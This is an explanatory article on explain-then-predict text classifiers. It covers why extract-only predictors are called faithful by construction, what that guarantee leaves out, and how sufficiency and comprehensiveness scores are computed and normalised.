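# Are explain-then-predict models faithful by construction, and when can sufficiency tests be left out?

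## What is an explain-then-predict model, and what would make its explanation faithful?

An explain-then-predict model is a machine-learning model that first produces an explanation and then makes its prediction from that explanation. Most such models classify text, for example by labelling reviews as favourable or unfavourable, or claims as supported or refuted by a document. The explanation is usually a few words or sentences copied from the input, though some models generate new text. Researchers turned to this design because neural networks are accurate but opaque, and an explanation produced after a prediction may have little to do with how the network reached it. The design seems to avoid this problem because the explanation comes first and is all the predicting component has to work with. Several research groups describe such explanations as "faithful by construction", meaning that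 their accuracy follows from the model's architecture.

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) discusses a sixteen-word film review. Its writer calls the film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to waste any more words on it. The correct label is negative. Suppose a classifier outputs this label and a user wants to know why.

One option is a post hoc explanation, which comes after the prediction. The classifier processes all sixteen words and outputs "negative". A separate procedure then estimates how much each word mattered. It might delete the words one at a time, record how far the probability of "negative" falls, and highlight the words with the largest falls. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists several other scoring methods of this kind and points out that their main convenience is that they work on a finished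 classifier without retraining.

The other option is to choose the words before classifying. One component reads the review and picks out "extraordinarily horrendous". A second component receives only those two words and outputs "negative". A post hoc procedure might highlight the same words, but they would be an estimate about a computation that used the whole review. In an explain-then-predict model, they are the second component's entire input.

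### Selector, predictor and rationale

Let x be the input, a sequence of words. The selector, s, reads all of x and produces a mask, s(x), which is a list with a one for every word to keep and a zero for every word to drop. Multiplying the mask and the input position by position gives the rationale:

r = s(x) ⊙ x

The predictor, g, turns the rationale, r, into a label, so the whole model outputs g(r). For the film review, the mask has sixteen entries, with ones in the fourth and fifth places and zeros elsewhere. The rationale is "extraordinarily horrendous", and g(r) is "negative". Dropped words become blanks in r, so r preserves both the selected words and their positions.

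Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced this design for text in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They wanted a rationale to be short, coherent (phrases, not scattered words), and sufficient on its own to give nearly the same prediction as the full text. Their main example was about 1.5 million beer reviews with star ratings for look, smell and other aspects. If the model predicts five stars for look, it should also pick out a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

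The training data contained reviews and ratings but no marked rationales, so the selector had to learn its choices indirectly. For each review it assigns the words probabilities of being kept. The training procedure draws sample masks from these probabilities, lets the predictor rate the beer from each masked review, and adjusts both components together to lower the average of

cost = squared error of the rating + λ₁ × (number of words kept) + λ₂ × (number of switches between keeping and dropping)

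The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily the training objective penalizes length and fragmentation. Two adjacent words in the middle of a review count as two kept words and two switches, while two separated words count as two kept words and four switches. The selector and predictor are trained jointly, so the selector learns to pick words that work well with this particular predictor, and the predictor learns to use whatever this selector picks. Nothing in that objective depends on how a human reader would interpret the words. Lei and colleagues assumed that a short selection is interpretable and concentrated on making it sufficient.

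They then checked the selections against 994 reviews in which people had labelled each sentence by the aspect it describes. When the selector kept 14% of the words as the rationale for the appearance rating, 96% of those words fell in sentences about the beer's appearance. A comparison model that used attention, which gives each word a weight, reached 81%, and a simpler classifier based on word pairs reached 38%. These figures measure whether the extract is on the right topic according to people, not how the predictor gets from the extract to a rating.

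The names of the parts vary a lot between papers. Lei and colleagues call the selector a "generator" and the predictor an "encoder". In *ERASER*, a widely used collection of datasets for testing rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) call the selector the "encoder" and the predictor the "decoder", so "encoder" means the predictor in one paper and the selector in the other. Wiegreffe and Marasović prefer "highlight" to "rationale" for an extract, because "rationale" suggests a human-like intention behind the choice of words. The older term, "rationale", is still used, but its technical sense implies no intention.

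### Extracts, free text and joint models

An extract can only contain what is in the input, which is too little for some tasks. In another example from Wiegreffe and Marasović, a model has to compare two sentences. In one, a white race dog is running on a track, and in the other, the dog is running around his yard. The label is "contradiction", and the human explanation is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. Neither sentence contains that fact, so highlighting "track" and "yard" would point to the conflict without explaining it.

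For this reason researchers have built three families of models that generate their own explanations:

- An extractive pipeline selects part of the input and predicts from that part alone. Another name for it is a select-then-predict model.
- A free-text pipeline generates an explanation in new words and passes only that text to a separate predictor.
- A joint model produces the label and the explanation together, with the full input available throughout. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, call this a self-rationalizing model and describe it as the most common approach to free-text explanation.

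The boundary between pipelines and joint models depends on what the predictor receives, and the literature uses "explain-then-predict" inconsistently on this point. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods in natural language processing (NLP), reserves the term for models that compute the prediction as g(r), where the explanation r is the predictor's only input. Sun uses it for any model that generates the explanation before the label, and in Sun's formula the predictor also receives the original input x, so the prediction is g(x, r).

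A predictor with access to x can compute the label from x without using r, even if r was produced first. Lyu and colleagues therefore class such systems with the joint models. Only the strict version, in which the predictor has no access to x, gives any support to the idea that the architecture guarantees a faithful explanation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what led the model to its prediction, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* because many papers had blurred it, and it is still standard in work as recent as Sun's thesis.

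Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference between faithful and plausible explanations with two extreme cases. In the first, the explanation of a prediction is a copy of every weight in the network. It is perfectly faithful, since the weights determine everything the network does, but no reader could learn anything from it. In the second, someone asks users which features they would go by, then presents their answers back to them as an account of how the model works. The users will find this account entirely plausible, but it is worthless as a description of the model because nobody consulted the model in producing it.

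Plausible explanations with no guarantee of faithfulness also arise in ordinary practice. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then explains a classifier's decisions. This training makes its explanations resemble what people write but does not tie them to the classifier's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual grounds. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that setting.

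Researchers often measure plausibility by how much the words a model highlights overlap with the words human annotators marked for the same item. Faithfulness can't be measured this way, because people cannot mark in advance what a network will rely on. According to Lyu and colleagues, the field still lacks a consistent formal definition of faithfulness, and papers tend to define it through whichever test they use.

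For extracts, however, researchers have a working criterion that requires no measurement. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) report in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that the literature accepts a highlight as faithful if the highlighted text was provably the predictor's only input. A select-then-predict model satisfies this by design. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) uses the same reasoning, describing restricting the predictor's input to the rationale as "ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification".

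This criterion is narrower than the definition of faithfulness because it covers only which words entered the predictor. A faithful explanation has to show what led the model to its prediction, and the model also includes a selector, which processes every word of the input.

### Three meanings of "sufficiency"

Much of the argument about these models turns on whether a rationale is "sufficient", and the word has three meanings in the literature.

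Sufficiency can mean a property that a good rationale ought to have. Lei and colleagues used it this way when they required the selected words to serve as a substitute for the original text. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) states the requirement as an equation, p(Y | R) = p(Y | X), where Y is the label, R the rationale and X the full text. The rationale must predict the label exactly as well as the full text does. The equation describes the relation between texts and labels and doesn't involve any particular classifier.

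Sufficiency alone is easy to achieve, since the full text satisfies the equation. The same paper therefore adds compactness, which limits the number of words and of separate fragments, and comprehensiveness, which requires the words left out to predict the label clearly less well than the rationale does. In the film review, "extraordinarily horrendous" is sufficient for the label "negative" but not comprehensive, because the writer's remark about not wasting any more words on the film remains, and it also points to a negative review.

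"Sufficiency" can also mean a score computed on a particular classifier. DeYoung and colleagues run the classifier on the full input and again on the rationale alone. Their score is the drop in the probability of the predicted class, so lower is better. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) reverses the scale so that higher is better, which can mislead anyone comparing scores across papers.

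A rationale that seems adequate to people can have a poor sufficiency score, because the score depends on the classifier. Carton and colleagues scored rationales marked by human annotators in six datasets. In five of them, the rationales scored worse with RoBERTa, the most accurate classifier they tried, than with much simpler statistical models. In one example, the first sentence has a man who "sits" on a couch, the second has a man who is "laying" down on it, and the annotator marked the conflicting words. When the classifier received only those words, its probability for its original label fell by 0.998, so the rationale scored 0.002 on the reversed scale, where 1 is best. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's failure to learn that sitting and lying down exclude each other.

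Finally, "sufficiency" can mean that a person can label the item from the rationale. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, using extracts from several sources, including their own select-then-predict system, FRESH. Three people labelled each of 100 film reviews from an extract alone, and the majority answer counted. Accuracy was 99% with human-marked rationales, 92% with continuous passages selected by FRESH, and still 84% with continuous passages chosen at random.

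The extracts in this experiment were about 30% of the length of a review, and a reader who has nearly a third of a film review can usually tell whether the writer liked the film, even if the passage was chosen at random. On a harder task, judging whether an answer to a question about a passage is true, readers' accuracy was 87% with human-marked rationales, 69% with continuous FRESH extracts and 65% with random ones. So a high score from human readers is weak evidence that the selector found the right words, unless random extracts of the same length do clearly worse. Jain and colleagues count sufficiency for human readers as part of plausibility, while DeYoung and colleagues count their sufficiency score as a measure of faithfulness.

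## Why is a predictor that sees only the extract called faithful by construction?

Researchers call such an extract faithful by construction because of a short argument about what reaches the predictor:

1. The predictor receives the extract, r, and nothing else from the input.
2. Once r is fixed, anything the predictor does not receive cannot influence its output.
3. Therefore, r contains everything in the input that the predictor used.

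The second premise is close to a truism, because the predictor computes a function of the extract r, and a function's output depends only on its argument. The first premise, that the predictor sees only r, is a factual claim about how a particular system is built, so it needs checking case by case. Jain and colleagues rely on it when they call their extracts faithful because each extract was "the only text available to the predictor". DeYoung and colleagues likewise regard models that select a piece of text and discard the rest as "inherently faithful".

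The conclusion sets an upper limit on what the predictor used, but it doesn't show that every word in r mattered. Given "extraordinarily horrendous", the predictor may have ignored "extraordinarily". Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, acknowledge this limit in their own model, which selects whole sentences. The selected sentence is faithful as a unit, but it doesn't reveal whether the model used all the information in it. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) gives the property a more exact name, "certification of exclusion", which means that unselected input makes no contribution to the prediction.

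### What exclusion guarantees

The selector also reads the input, and a formula for the whole model shows where its influence comes in. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, treat the mask as a hidden random variable, z. The probability of label y given input x is then

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | z ⊙ x)

The sum runs over every possible mask. The first factor, p(z | x), is the selector's probability of choosing mask z given the whole input x. The second, p(y | z ⊙ x), is the predictor's probability of label y given only the words that z keeps.

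A text of n words has 2ⁿ possible masks. The sixteen-word film review has 65,536, and a beer review of average length in the data of Lei and colleagues has about 4 × 10⁴³, so their training procedure samples masks. At test time a system can use just one mask, for example by giving each word its most likely value. The sum then has a single term, and the model's output is g(r), as before.

The predictor's factor in the formula contains the input x only in the form z ⊙ x. The guarantee is therefore that this factor is identical for any two inputs that agree on all the words z keeps. But the selector's factor contains all of x, so changing an unselected word can change which mask the selector chooses.

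Suppose the selector gives a probability of 0.9 to the mask that keeps "extraordinarily horrendous" and 0.1 to one that keeps only the remark about wasting words. Suppose also that the predictor's probability for "negative" is 0.98 from the first extract and 0.80 from the second. For the model as a whole,

p(negative | x) = 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.962

If someone edits a word that neither mask keeps, the values 0.98 and 0.80 cannot change. But the selector also processes that word, and it might now give each mask a probability of 0.5, lowering the total output to 0.89 even though the word appears in neither extract. With a single mask, the same edit either leaves the extract and prediction unchanged or replaces the extract with another one.

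This matters because, as Jain and colleagues point out, nobody can know without faithful explanations whether a model exploits sensitive features such as gender. For example, a model that screens job applications might extract only qualifications. The predictor then can't use the applicant's first name, but the selector could still use it and pass on weaker qualifications for women than for men. If it did, the model would discriminate even though all three steps of the argument were true of it.

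### How FRESH builds the guarantee in

Lei and colleagues' joint training is difficult because keeping or dropping a word is an all-or-nothing choice, so the training procedure has to estimate from noisy samples how the selector should change. When Jain and colleagues trained this model and that of Bastings and colleagues, both tended to select either the entire text or none of it. Their alternative, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), keeps the selector and predictor separate but trains them one after the other.

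Jain and colleagues first train a support model, an ordinary classifier that receives the full text and is built on BERT, a pretrained language network, or one of its variants. They use this model only to score each word's importance, and discard its predictions. One kind of score comes from attention. BERT classifies a text from the representation of a special marker placed at the start, so they take the attention weights from that marker to each word in the next-to-last layer. Another kind comes from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's representation.

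They then turn the scores into an extract of k words. The top-k method keeps the k highest-scoring words wherever they appear, and the contiguous method keeps the unbroken passage of k words with the highest total score. If six words score 0.30, 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, and k is 2, the top-k method keeps the first and fourth words, while the contiguous method keeps the fourth and fifth. For datasets with human-marked rationales, Jain and colleagues set k to the average length of those rationales, rounded to the nearest tenth of the document. For the other datasets, they set it to 20% of the document.

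Finally, they pair each extract with the label of the text it came from and train a new classifier on these pairs. This classifier never receives a full document, in training or in use.

The importance scores do not have to be faithful to the support model. Researchers have disputed whether attention weights explain anything, but in FRESH the weights only have to locate useful words. The extract is faithful to the final classifier but does not explain the support model. Bad scores would produce poor extracts and a less accurate classifier, but the exclusion argument would still hold, even if the selector picked words at random.

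Accuracy is therefore a separate question, and Jain and colleagues tested it in 2020 on five datasets. They measured macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the classes. The best value is 1. For comparison, they trained a full-text classifier and a version of Lei and colleagues' jointly trained model, also rebuilt on BERT.

| Dataset (2020 results) | Task | Text kept | Full text | FRESH | Joint training |
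|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Sentiment of a sentence | 20% | .90 | .81 | .74 |
| AGNews | Topic of a news item | 20% | .94 | .91 | .92 |
| Evidence Inference | Reported effect of a medical treatment | 10% | .73 | .68 | .53 |
| Movies | Sentiment of a film review | 30% | .95 | .94 | .87 |
| MultiRC | Whether an answer about a passage is true | 20% | .68 | .67 | .64 |

The FRESH column gives the best of four variants for each dataset and the joint column the better of two, so both slightly overstate performance. FRESH loses only .01 on film reviews, which average about 730 words, and on MultiRC, whose documents average about 300. It loses most on SST, where sentences average 17 words and a fifth of a sentence is three or four words. FRESH was also far more stable than the jointly trained model. Over five training runs on SST with contiguous extracts, the joint model's score ranged from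 .49 to .83, while FRESH with attention scores stayed between .80 and .82.

The gap between the full-text column and the FRESH column is the performance lost by hiding the rest of the text from the classifier. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* avoids this loss by training the classifier on unaltered inputs, so that the rationales "do not dictate the classification result". But a classifier that receives the whole text does not satisfy the first premise, so the faithfulness of its rationales has to be tested by experiment, as that paper does.

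### What the exclusion depends on

A system can display a short extract to its users while its predictor has access to much more. The first premise holds only under certain engineering conditions:

- The mask is hard, meaning that every word gets a weight of exactly zero or one.
- The predictor builds its representations from the extract alone, without reusing any that an earlier component computed from the full text.
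- There is no side channel through which the selector passes other information to the predictor.

A soft mask breaks the first condition because even a word with a weight of 0.01 contributes to the prediction. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* considers a text of two sentences, one more informative than the other. The best soft solution usually gives some weight to both, since the predictor then has more information. It may even give more weight to the less informative sentence. Soft masks are easier to train, however, so the paper's own system, A2R, trains one predictor on soft weights and another on hard selections, then discards the soft one before use.

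Bastings and colleagues' masks are mostly hard. Their method draws a number between 0 and 1, stretches the range slightly beyond both ends, and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, so exact zeros and ones are common. At test time, a word can still receive a fraction if an intermediate value is more likely than either extreme. Words with a weight of exactly zero are excluded, as the argument requires. Words with fractional weights still reach the predictor, so Bastings and colleagues are right to count every word with a nonzero weight as selected. Even then, a plain highlight would not show readers the fractions, although they affect the predictor's input.

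The second condition is easier to overlook. Modern language networks represent each word as a contextual embedding, a list of numbers computed from the word and the text around it. A system could run such a network over the whole film review and then keep only the embeddings of "extraordinarily" and "horrendous". Its highlight would look the same as one from FRESH, but the two embeddings could carry information about any of the other fourteen words. Jain and colleagues raise this objection against heatmaps of attention weights, which users read as scores for individual words. FRESH avoids the problem because its final classifier starts again from the selected words.

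Experiments on images suggest how much can leak in this way. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process them much as language networks process words. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, distinguish early masking, which removes patches before the predictor processes the image, from late masking, which removes them from features already computed on the full image. They tested models that classify 200 bird species with the background masked out, using masks from a segmentation model trained with human supervision. On familiar backgrounds, accuracy was 91.4% with early masking and 90.7% with late masking. On unfamiliar backgrounds, it was 88.8% with early masking and 74.8% with late masking. The late-masked classifier evidently relied on backgrounds that its mask was supposed to remove.

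Aniraj and colleagues then built a system that learns its own masks and enforces them inside every attention layer of the predictor. Before the layer turns its scores into weights, they add minus infinity to the score of any pair that includes a dropped patch. The weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so these pairs get a weight of exactly zero. This system reached 86.1% accuracy on the unfamiliar backgrounds. Accuracy fell only to 85.7% when they replaced the hard masks with soft ones, but to 76.0% when they removed the second stage, which left a late-masking model. In this test, reusing features from the full image did much more harm than using soft weights.

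*Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas et al., 2026) measures this more directly. It trains a simple classifier on the features of one part of an object, such as a bird's wing, to predict attributes of every part, such as the shape of the bill. If the features were local, the wing's features would predict the bill's shape poorly. Part specificity is the average precision from the correct part minus that from the wrong parts. For DINOv3, a widely used vision network, it was 0.019 on birds with late masking and 0.070 with early masking, which prevents information from passing between parts. On faces it was 0.036 and 0.266. Some success from the wrong part is legitimate, because the colours of a bird's head and wings tend to go together, and the early-masked figures allow for this. The amount of leakage in text may differ, but attention mixes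 words in the same way as it mixes image patches.

Hard masks keep unselected regions out of the prediction, but they do not make the selector find the right region. In the same study, the researchers checked whether the region of a chest X-ray that gave the most confident prediction of a disease overlapped the area that radiologists had marked. It did in 58% of cases with late masking, 56% with hard early masks, and 28% with soft early masks. The rate rose to 76% only when they combined hard masks with a training method that used the predictor's errors to correct the selector.

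The third condition is that the selector and predictor are independent. DeYoung and colleagues say in a footnote that their view of these models as inherently faithful assumes this. A predictor that also received the selector's internal state, or its confidence in each word, would violate the condition. Sharing parameters need not violate it, as the model of Glockner and colleagues shows. It uses one BERT network for both jobs but runs it on each sentence of a document separately. Each run produces a score for every label, the sentence with the highest score becomes the rationale, and its top label becomes the prediction. The other sentences can affect the output only through this comparison of scores. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the model's accuracy was 90.1%, against 90.2% for BERT with the full document. On film reviews it was 60.6%, against 90.1%, mainly because a review often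 contains evidence for both labels.

Joint training doesn't violate exclusion either, because after training, Lei and colleagues' predictor has no more access to the unselected words than the one in FRESH. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the pattern of selected positions can come to encode the label by itself.

### When there is also a question

In question-answering tasks, the predictor receives a query as well as the extract. For MultiRC and Evidence Inference, Jain and colleagues' models take a query and a passage, and the extract comes only from the passage. The prediction is therefore g(q, r), where q is the query and r is the extract, so the argument shows only that r contains everything in the passage that the predictor used.

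Even when the extract is the only part of the passage that a classifier sees, it may contribute nothing to the result. One MultiRC item asks what the only difference is between a reflection in a mirror and the actual image, and proposes the answer "It is exactly the same". The correct label is "false". Since the question presupposes a difference, a classifier could reject this answer from the wording of the question and answer alone. Glockner and colleagues allow for such cases by giving their model an additional option that contains the query and no sentence from the document. When that option scores highest, users can see that the model did not use the document.

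### The limits its authors acknowledge

The guarantee in FRESH holds however complex the final classifier is, which is a large part of its appeal. For the same reason, it gives no information about what happens inside either component. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot readily explain why the extractor chose one extract over another, and that they do not clearly understand how the classifier uses the extract to reach a label. For a film review of average length, the extract is more than 200 words long, and the computation that turns those words into "negative" is as opaque as in any other BERT classifier.

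## What do the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores measure?

Researchers test an explanation of a classifier that receives the whole text by deleting words from the input and recording how the output changes. DeYoung and colleagues standardized this test in ERASER, adapting two requirements from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. Besides the sufficiency score already described, they use a comprehensiveness score, which is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the classifier receives the text without the rationale.

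### Computing the scores

Let m(x) be the probability that the classifier gives, from the full text x, to the class it predicts. Let r be the rationale and x∖r the text that remains after someone deletes the rationale. Then

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

All three probabilities are for the same class. If the classifier labels a film review "negative", that class is "negative", even if the label is wrong.

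Suppose the probability is .90 on the full review, .85 on the rationale alone and .60 on the remaining words. Sufficiency is .90 − .85 = .05, and comprehensiveness is .90 − .60 = .30. Low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness are good, so this rationale does well on sufficiency and moderately on comprehensiveness. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident without the rationale, which would be odd if the rationale were the reason for its prediction.

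Neither formula penalizes length, so a rationale consisting of the entire text does very well on both scores, as Carton and colleagues point out. A fair comparison therefore needs rationales of similar length, which is awkward for methods that give every word an importance score without choosing any. DeYoung and colleagues suggest keeping the top-scoring words up to the average length of human-marked rationales in the dataset. Their other solution is to compute sufficiency and comprehensiveness at several lengths, using the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words, and average the results for each measure. They call this average the "area over the perturbation curve", or AOPC.

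Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of .90 on a full 100-word review, and .55, .70, .80, .85 and .90 on only the top one, five, ten, twenty and fifty words. The drops from the full review's probability are .35, .20, .10, .05 and 0, so the averaged sufficiency score is .14. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) defines the average this way. The formula printed in ERASER starts its sum at zero and divides by six, apparently counting an empty top group as well. If the probability on an empty input is .50, that formula gives a score of .18.

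### How the two scores come apart

Suppose a review calls a film both "dull" and "tedious". The model's probability for "negative" is .95 if either word is present and .50 if neither is. A rationale consisting of "dull" has a sufficiency score of 0, which is perfect. Removing "dull" leaves "tedious" in the text, so the probability stays at .95 and the comprehensiveness score is also 0, which is very poor.

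Carton and colleagues found a real case of this in a Wikipedia comment that contained two personal attacks, only one of which the human annotator had marked. The rationale's sufficiency was 1.0, the best score on their reversed scale, but its comprehensiveness was .001.

The opposite pattern appears when a classifier needs two words together. Suppose the probability of "negative" is .95 when a review contains both "not" and "funny", and .50 when either is missing. The rationale "not" then has a comprehensiveness score of .45, as high as if the whole review were deleted. Its sufficiency score is also .45, no better than an empty rationale's. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct an example where the two scores rank two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders.

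### Results against a random baseline

A score of .19 is hard to interpret without a comparison, so DeYoung and colleagues also scored random orderings of the words, averaging over ten runs. They compared the random orderings with those from three methods of assigning importance: attention weights, gradients and LIME, which runs the classifier on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the results. They used the same classifier within each dataset, so only the ordering of the words differed. The table gives the averaged scores for film reviews and for e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one short sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

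| Importance method | Film reviews: comprehensiveness (high is good) | Film reviews: sufficiency (low is good) | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness (high is good) | e-SNLI: sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | .129 | .097 | .105 | .583 |
| Gradients | .142 | .112 | .180 | .472 |
| LIME | .187 | .093 | .437 | .389 |
| Random | .058 | .330 | .081 | .487 |

LIME has the best scores in all four columns. On film reviews, all three methods clearly beat the random ordering. On e-SNLI, attention does worse than random on sufficiency, and gradients do only slightly better than random.

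The two datasets also have very different score ranges, partly because of text length. An e-SNLI item averages 16 words, so its top 1% or 5% is at most one word, which is seldom enough for a classifier to make a confident prediction. This raises the averaged sufficiency score for every method. Film reviews are far longer and usually contain many signs of the writer's opinion, so plenty of evidence remains after a deletion and comprehensiveness stays low. LIME's sufficiency scores of .093 on film reviews and .389 on e-SNLI therefore don't show that it explains the film review classifier four times as well.

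LIME may also have an advantage because it estimates importance by altering the input, much as the scores do. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) report the objection that deletion-based metrics are themselves a kind of importance method, so a good result might only mean that the explanation method resembles the metric. DeYoung and colleagues present their metrics as a starting point and say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question.

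### Normalisation and dependence on the classifier

Carton and colleagues noticed that a classifier's default answer can distort both scores. One of their datasets consists of Wikipedia comments that people labelled as personal attacks or not. Annotators marked the attacking words, so a harmless comment such as "makes sense . have a good one ." has an empty human rationale. The classifier had learned to predict "no attack" even from an empty input, so the empty rationale had a nearly perfect sufficiency of .971 on the reversed scale and a comprehensiveness of 0.

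Their remedy is to measure each score against the "null difference", which is the fall in probability from the full text to an empty input. In the earlier example, if the probability of "negative" on an empty input is .50, the null difference is .90 − .50 = .40. On the reversed scale, sufficiency is 1 − .05 = .95 for the rationale and 1 − .40 = .60 for the empty input. The normalised scores are

normalised sufficiency = (.95 − .60) / (1 − .60) = .875

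normalised comprehensiveness = .30 / .40 = .75

Higher scores are now better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The rationale alone preserves 87.5% of the confidence that the full text adds to the classifier's default, and deleting the rationale removes 75% of that added confidence.

Normalisation changed some of the conclusions about human-marked rationales. It showed that rationales for harmless Wikipedia comments were barely more informative than an empty input. It also removed most of the difference in comprehensiveness on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, where rationales for refuted claims had scored much higher than those for supported claims. Similar differences between classes remained for film reviews and MultiRC, so the classifier's default answer cannot explain them.

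Even so, human rationales often scored poorly. Sometimes the annotator had made a mistake. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, one annotator marked the release date but not the album's title, and the reversed sufficiency score was .005. In other cases the classifier had not learned the rule the annotator was applying. For the same human rationales, comprehensiveness was between about .3 and .5 with RoBERTa, the most accurate classifier, and far lower with simpler statistical models. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but its sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores continued to fluctuate.

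A rationale can get a poor sufficiency score even when it contains the information needed for the correct answer. On MultiRC, human rationales had an average reversed sufficiency of .85, yet RoBERTa's accuracy rose when it received only those rationales. Sufficiency is measured against the classifier's original prediction, so a rationale that corrects a mistake gets a worse score. Carton and colleagues trained new classifiers on the rationales alone. In four of the six datasets, these were more accurate on rationales than classifiers trained on full texts, which suggests that some of the loss came from unfamiliar, shortened inputs.

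To learn more about a rationale's contents, they deleted a growing share of its words at random and plotted the normalised scores. If sufficiency falls slowly, the rationale contains irrelevant or redundant words. Comprehensiveness shows which kind, because it falls quickly when redundant but predictive words are returned to the rest of the text and hardly changes when irrelevant ones are. By this test, human rationales for film reviews were highly redundant, and those for MultiRC contained sentences that the classifier needed together.

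Normalising by the empty input still does not make scores comparable across classifiers. Edin and colleagues show this with two toy models that add up the weights of four features. The first has weights of .4, .3, .2 and .1, and the second .7, .2, .1 and 0. An explanation that ranks the features perfectly by their true importance, averaged over every step of deletion, gets a comprehensiveness of .75 for the first model and .90 for the second, and a sufficiency of .50 for the first and .35 for the second. The second model has better scores only because it relies on fewer features. Both models output 1 on the full input and 0 on an empty one, so dividing by the null difference would not change these scores.

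Edin and colleagues instead search for the orderings of words that give the highest and lowest possible averages for a particular classifier and text. They then compute

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

In the toy case, the correct ordering now gets a perfect score for both models. On short restaurant and shop reviews, the highest possible average comprehensiveness was around .3 for one real classifier and .8 for another, so a score of .25 would be nearly ideal for the first and poor for the second. Across five datasets, normalisation often changed the ranking of classifiers but left the ranking of importance methods almost unchanged, with rank correlations of .81 to .99. The original averages are therefore adequate for comparing methods on one classifier, but Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that had used them to compare different classifiers.

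### Soft versions of the scores

Deleting whole words also creates out-of-distribution inputs and treats all selected words alike. If two methods both choose "like" and "movie" as the top two words but weight them differently, they get identical scores at that length.

In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) replace deletion with partial masking. Their method randomly sets to zero some of the numbers that represent each word. For soft sufficiency, the chance of keeping each number equals the word's importance score. If 768 numbers represent each word, a word with an importance of .9 keeps about 691, and one with an importance of .1 keeps about 77. For soft comprehensiveness, the importance score is instead the chance of setting each number to zero, so more important words lose more. The rest of the calculation follows Carton and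 colleagues' normalised formulas, and the method doesn't require choosing a rationale length.

Zhao and Aletras compared metrics without knowing the true explanation by using diagnosticity, a test from Chan and colleagues. Diagnosticity is the share of cases in which a metric gives a better score to a real importance method than to random importance scores for the same text. Chan and colleagues had tested six metrics and found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness had the highest diagnosticity and took little computation. They also found that metrics can contradict each other. For one sentence from a film review, LIME was the best of four methods by the share of words that must be deleted to change the label, but the worst by sufficiency.

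In Zhao and Aletras's experiments, using the soft versions of the metrics raised diagnosticity from .394 to .529 for comprehensiveness and from .349 to .462 for sufficiency. However, soft sufficiency did worse than the hard version on AGNews, and soft comprehensiveness did slightly worse on MultiRC. The absolute figures are also low, since a coin toss between the real and random scores would reach about .5. Counting ties as failures lowers the results somewhat, but they are still weak support for using any of the four metrics to judge a single explanation.

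Later work found that a study's conclusion can depend on whether it uses the hard or soft scores. Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, divided each score by its random baseline, so that 1 means no better than random. For one pair of French models, hard comprehensiveness was 1.510 for the monolingual model and 1.055 for the multilingual one, while soft comprehensiveness was 1.095 and 1.099. The hard scores may have exaggerated the difference, since they varied with the rationale length and with how each model splits words into pieces. But the soft scores may be less able to detect a difference, since they were close to 1 in many of the comparisons.

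Soft masking is also biased, as Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. In their version, a word's importance score is its chance of being kept whole. If one method's scores average .6 and another's .3, the first keeps about six words in ten and the second about three, so the first can get better sufficiency just by keeping more text. Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power, chosen so that both methods keep the same expected share of words. For example, taking square roots turns scores of .81, .25 and .04 into .9, .5 and .2, which raises the average from .37 to .53. With this correction, no importance method was consistently best on sufficiency for the Llama and Mistral language models.

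### Versions in use in 2025 and 2026

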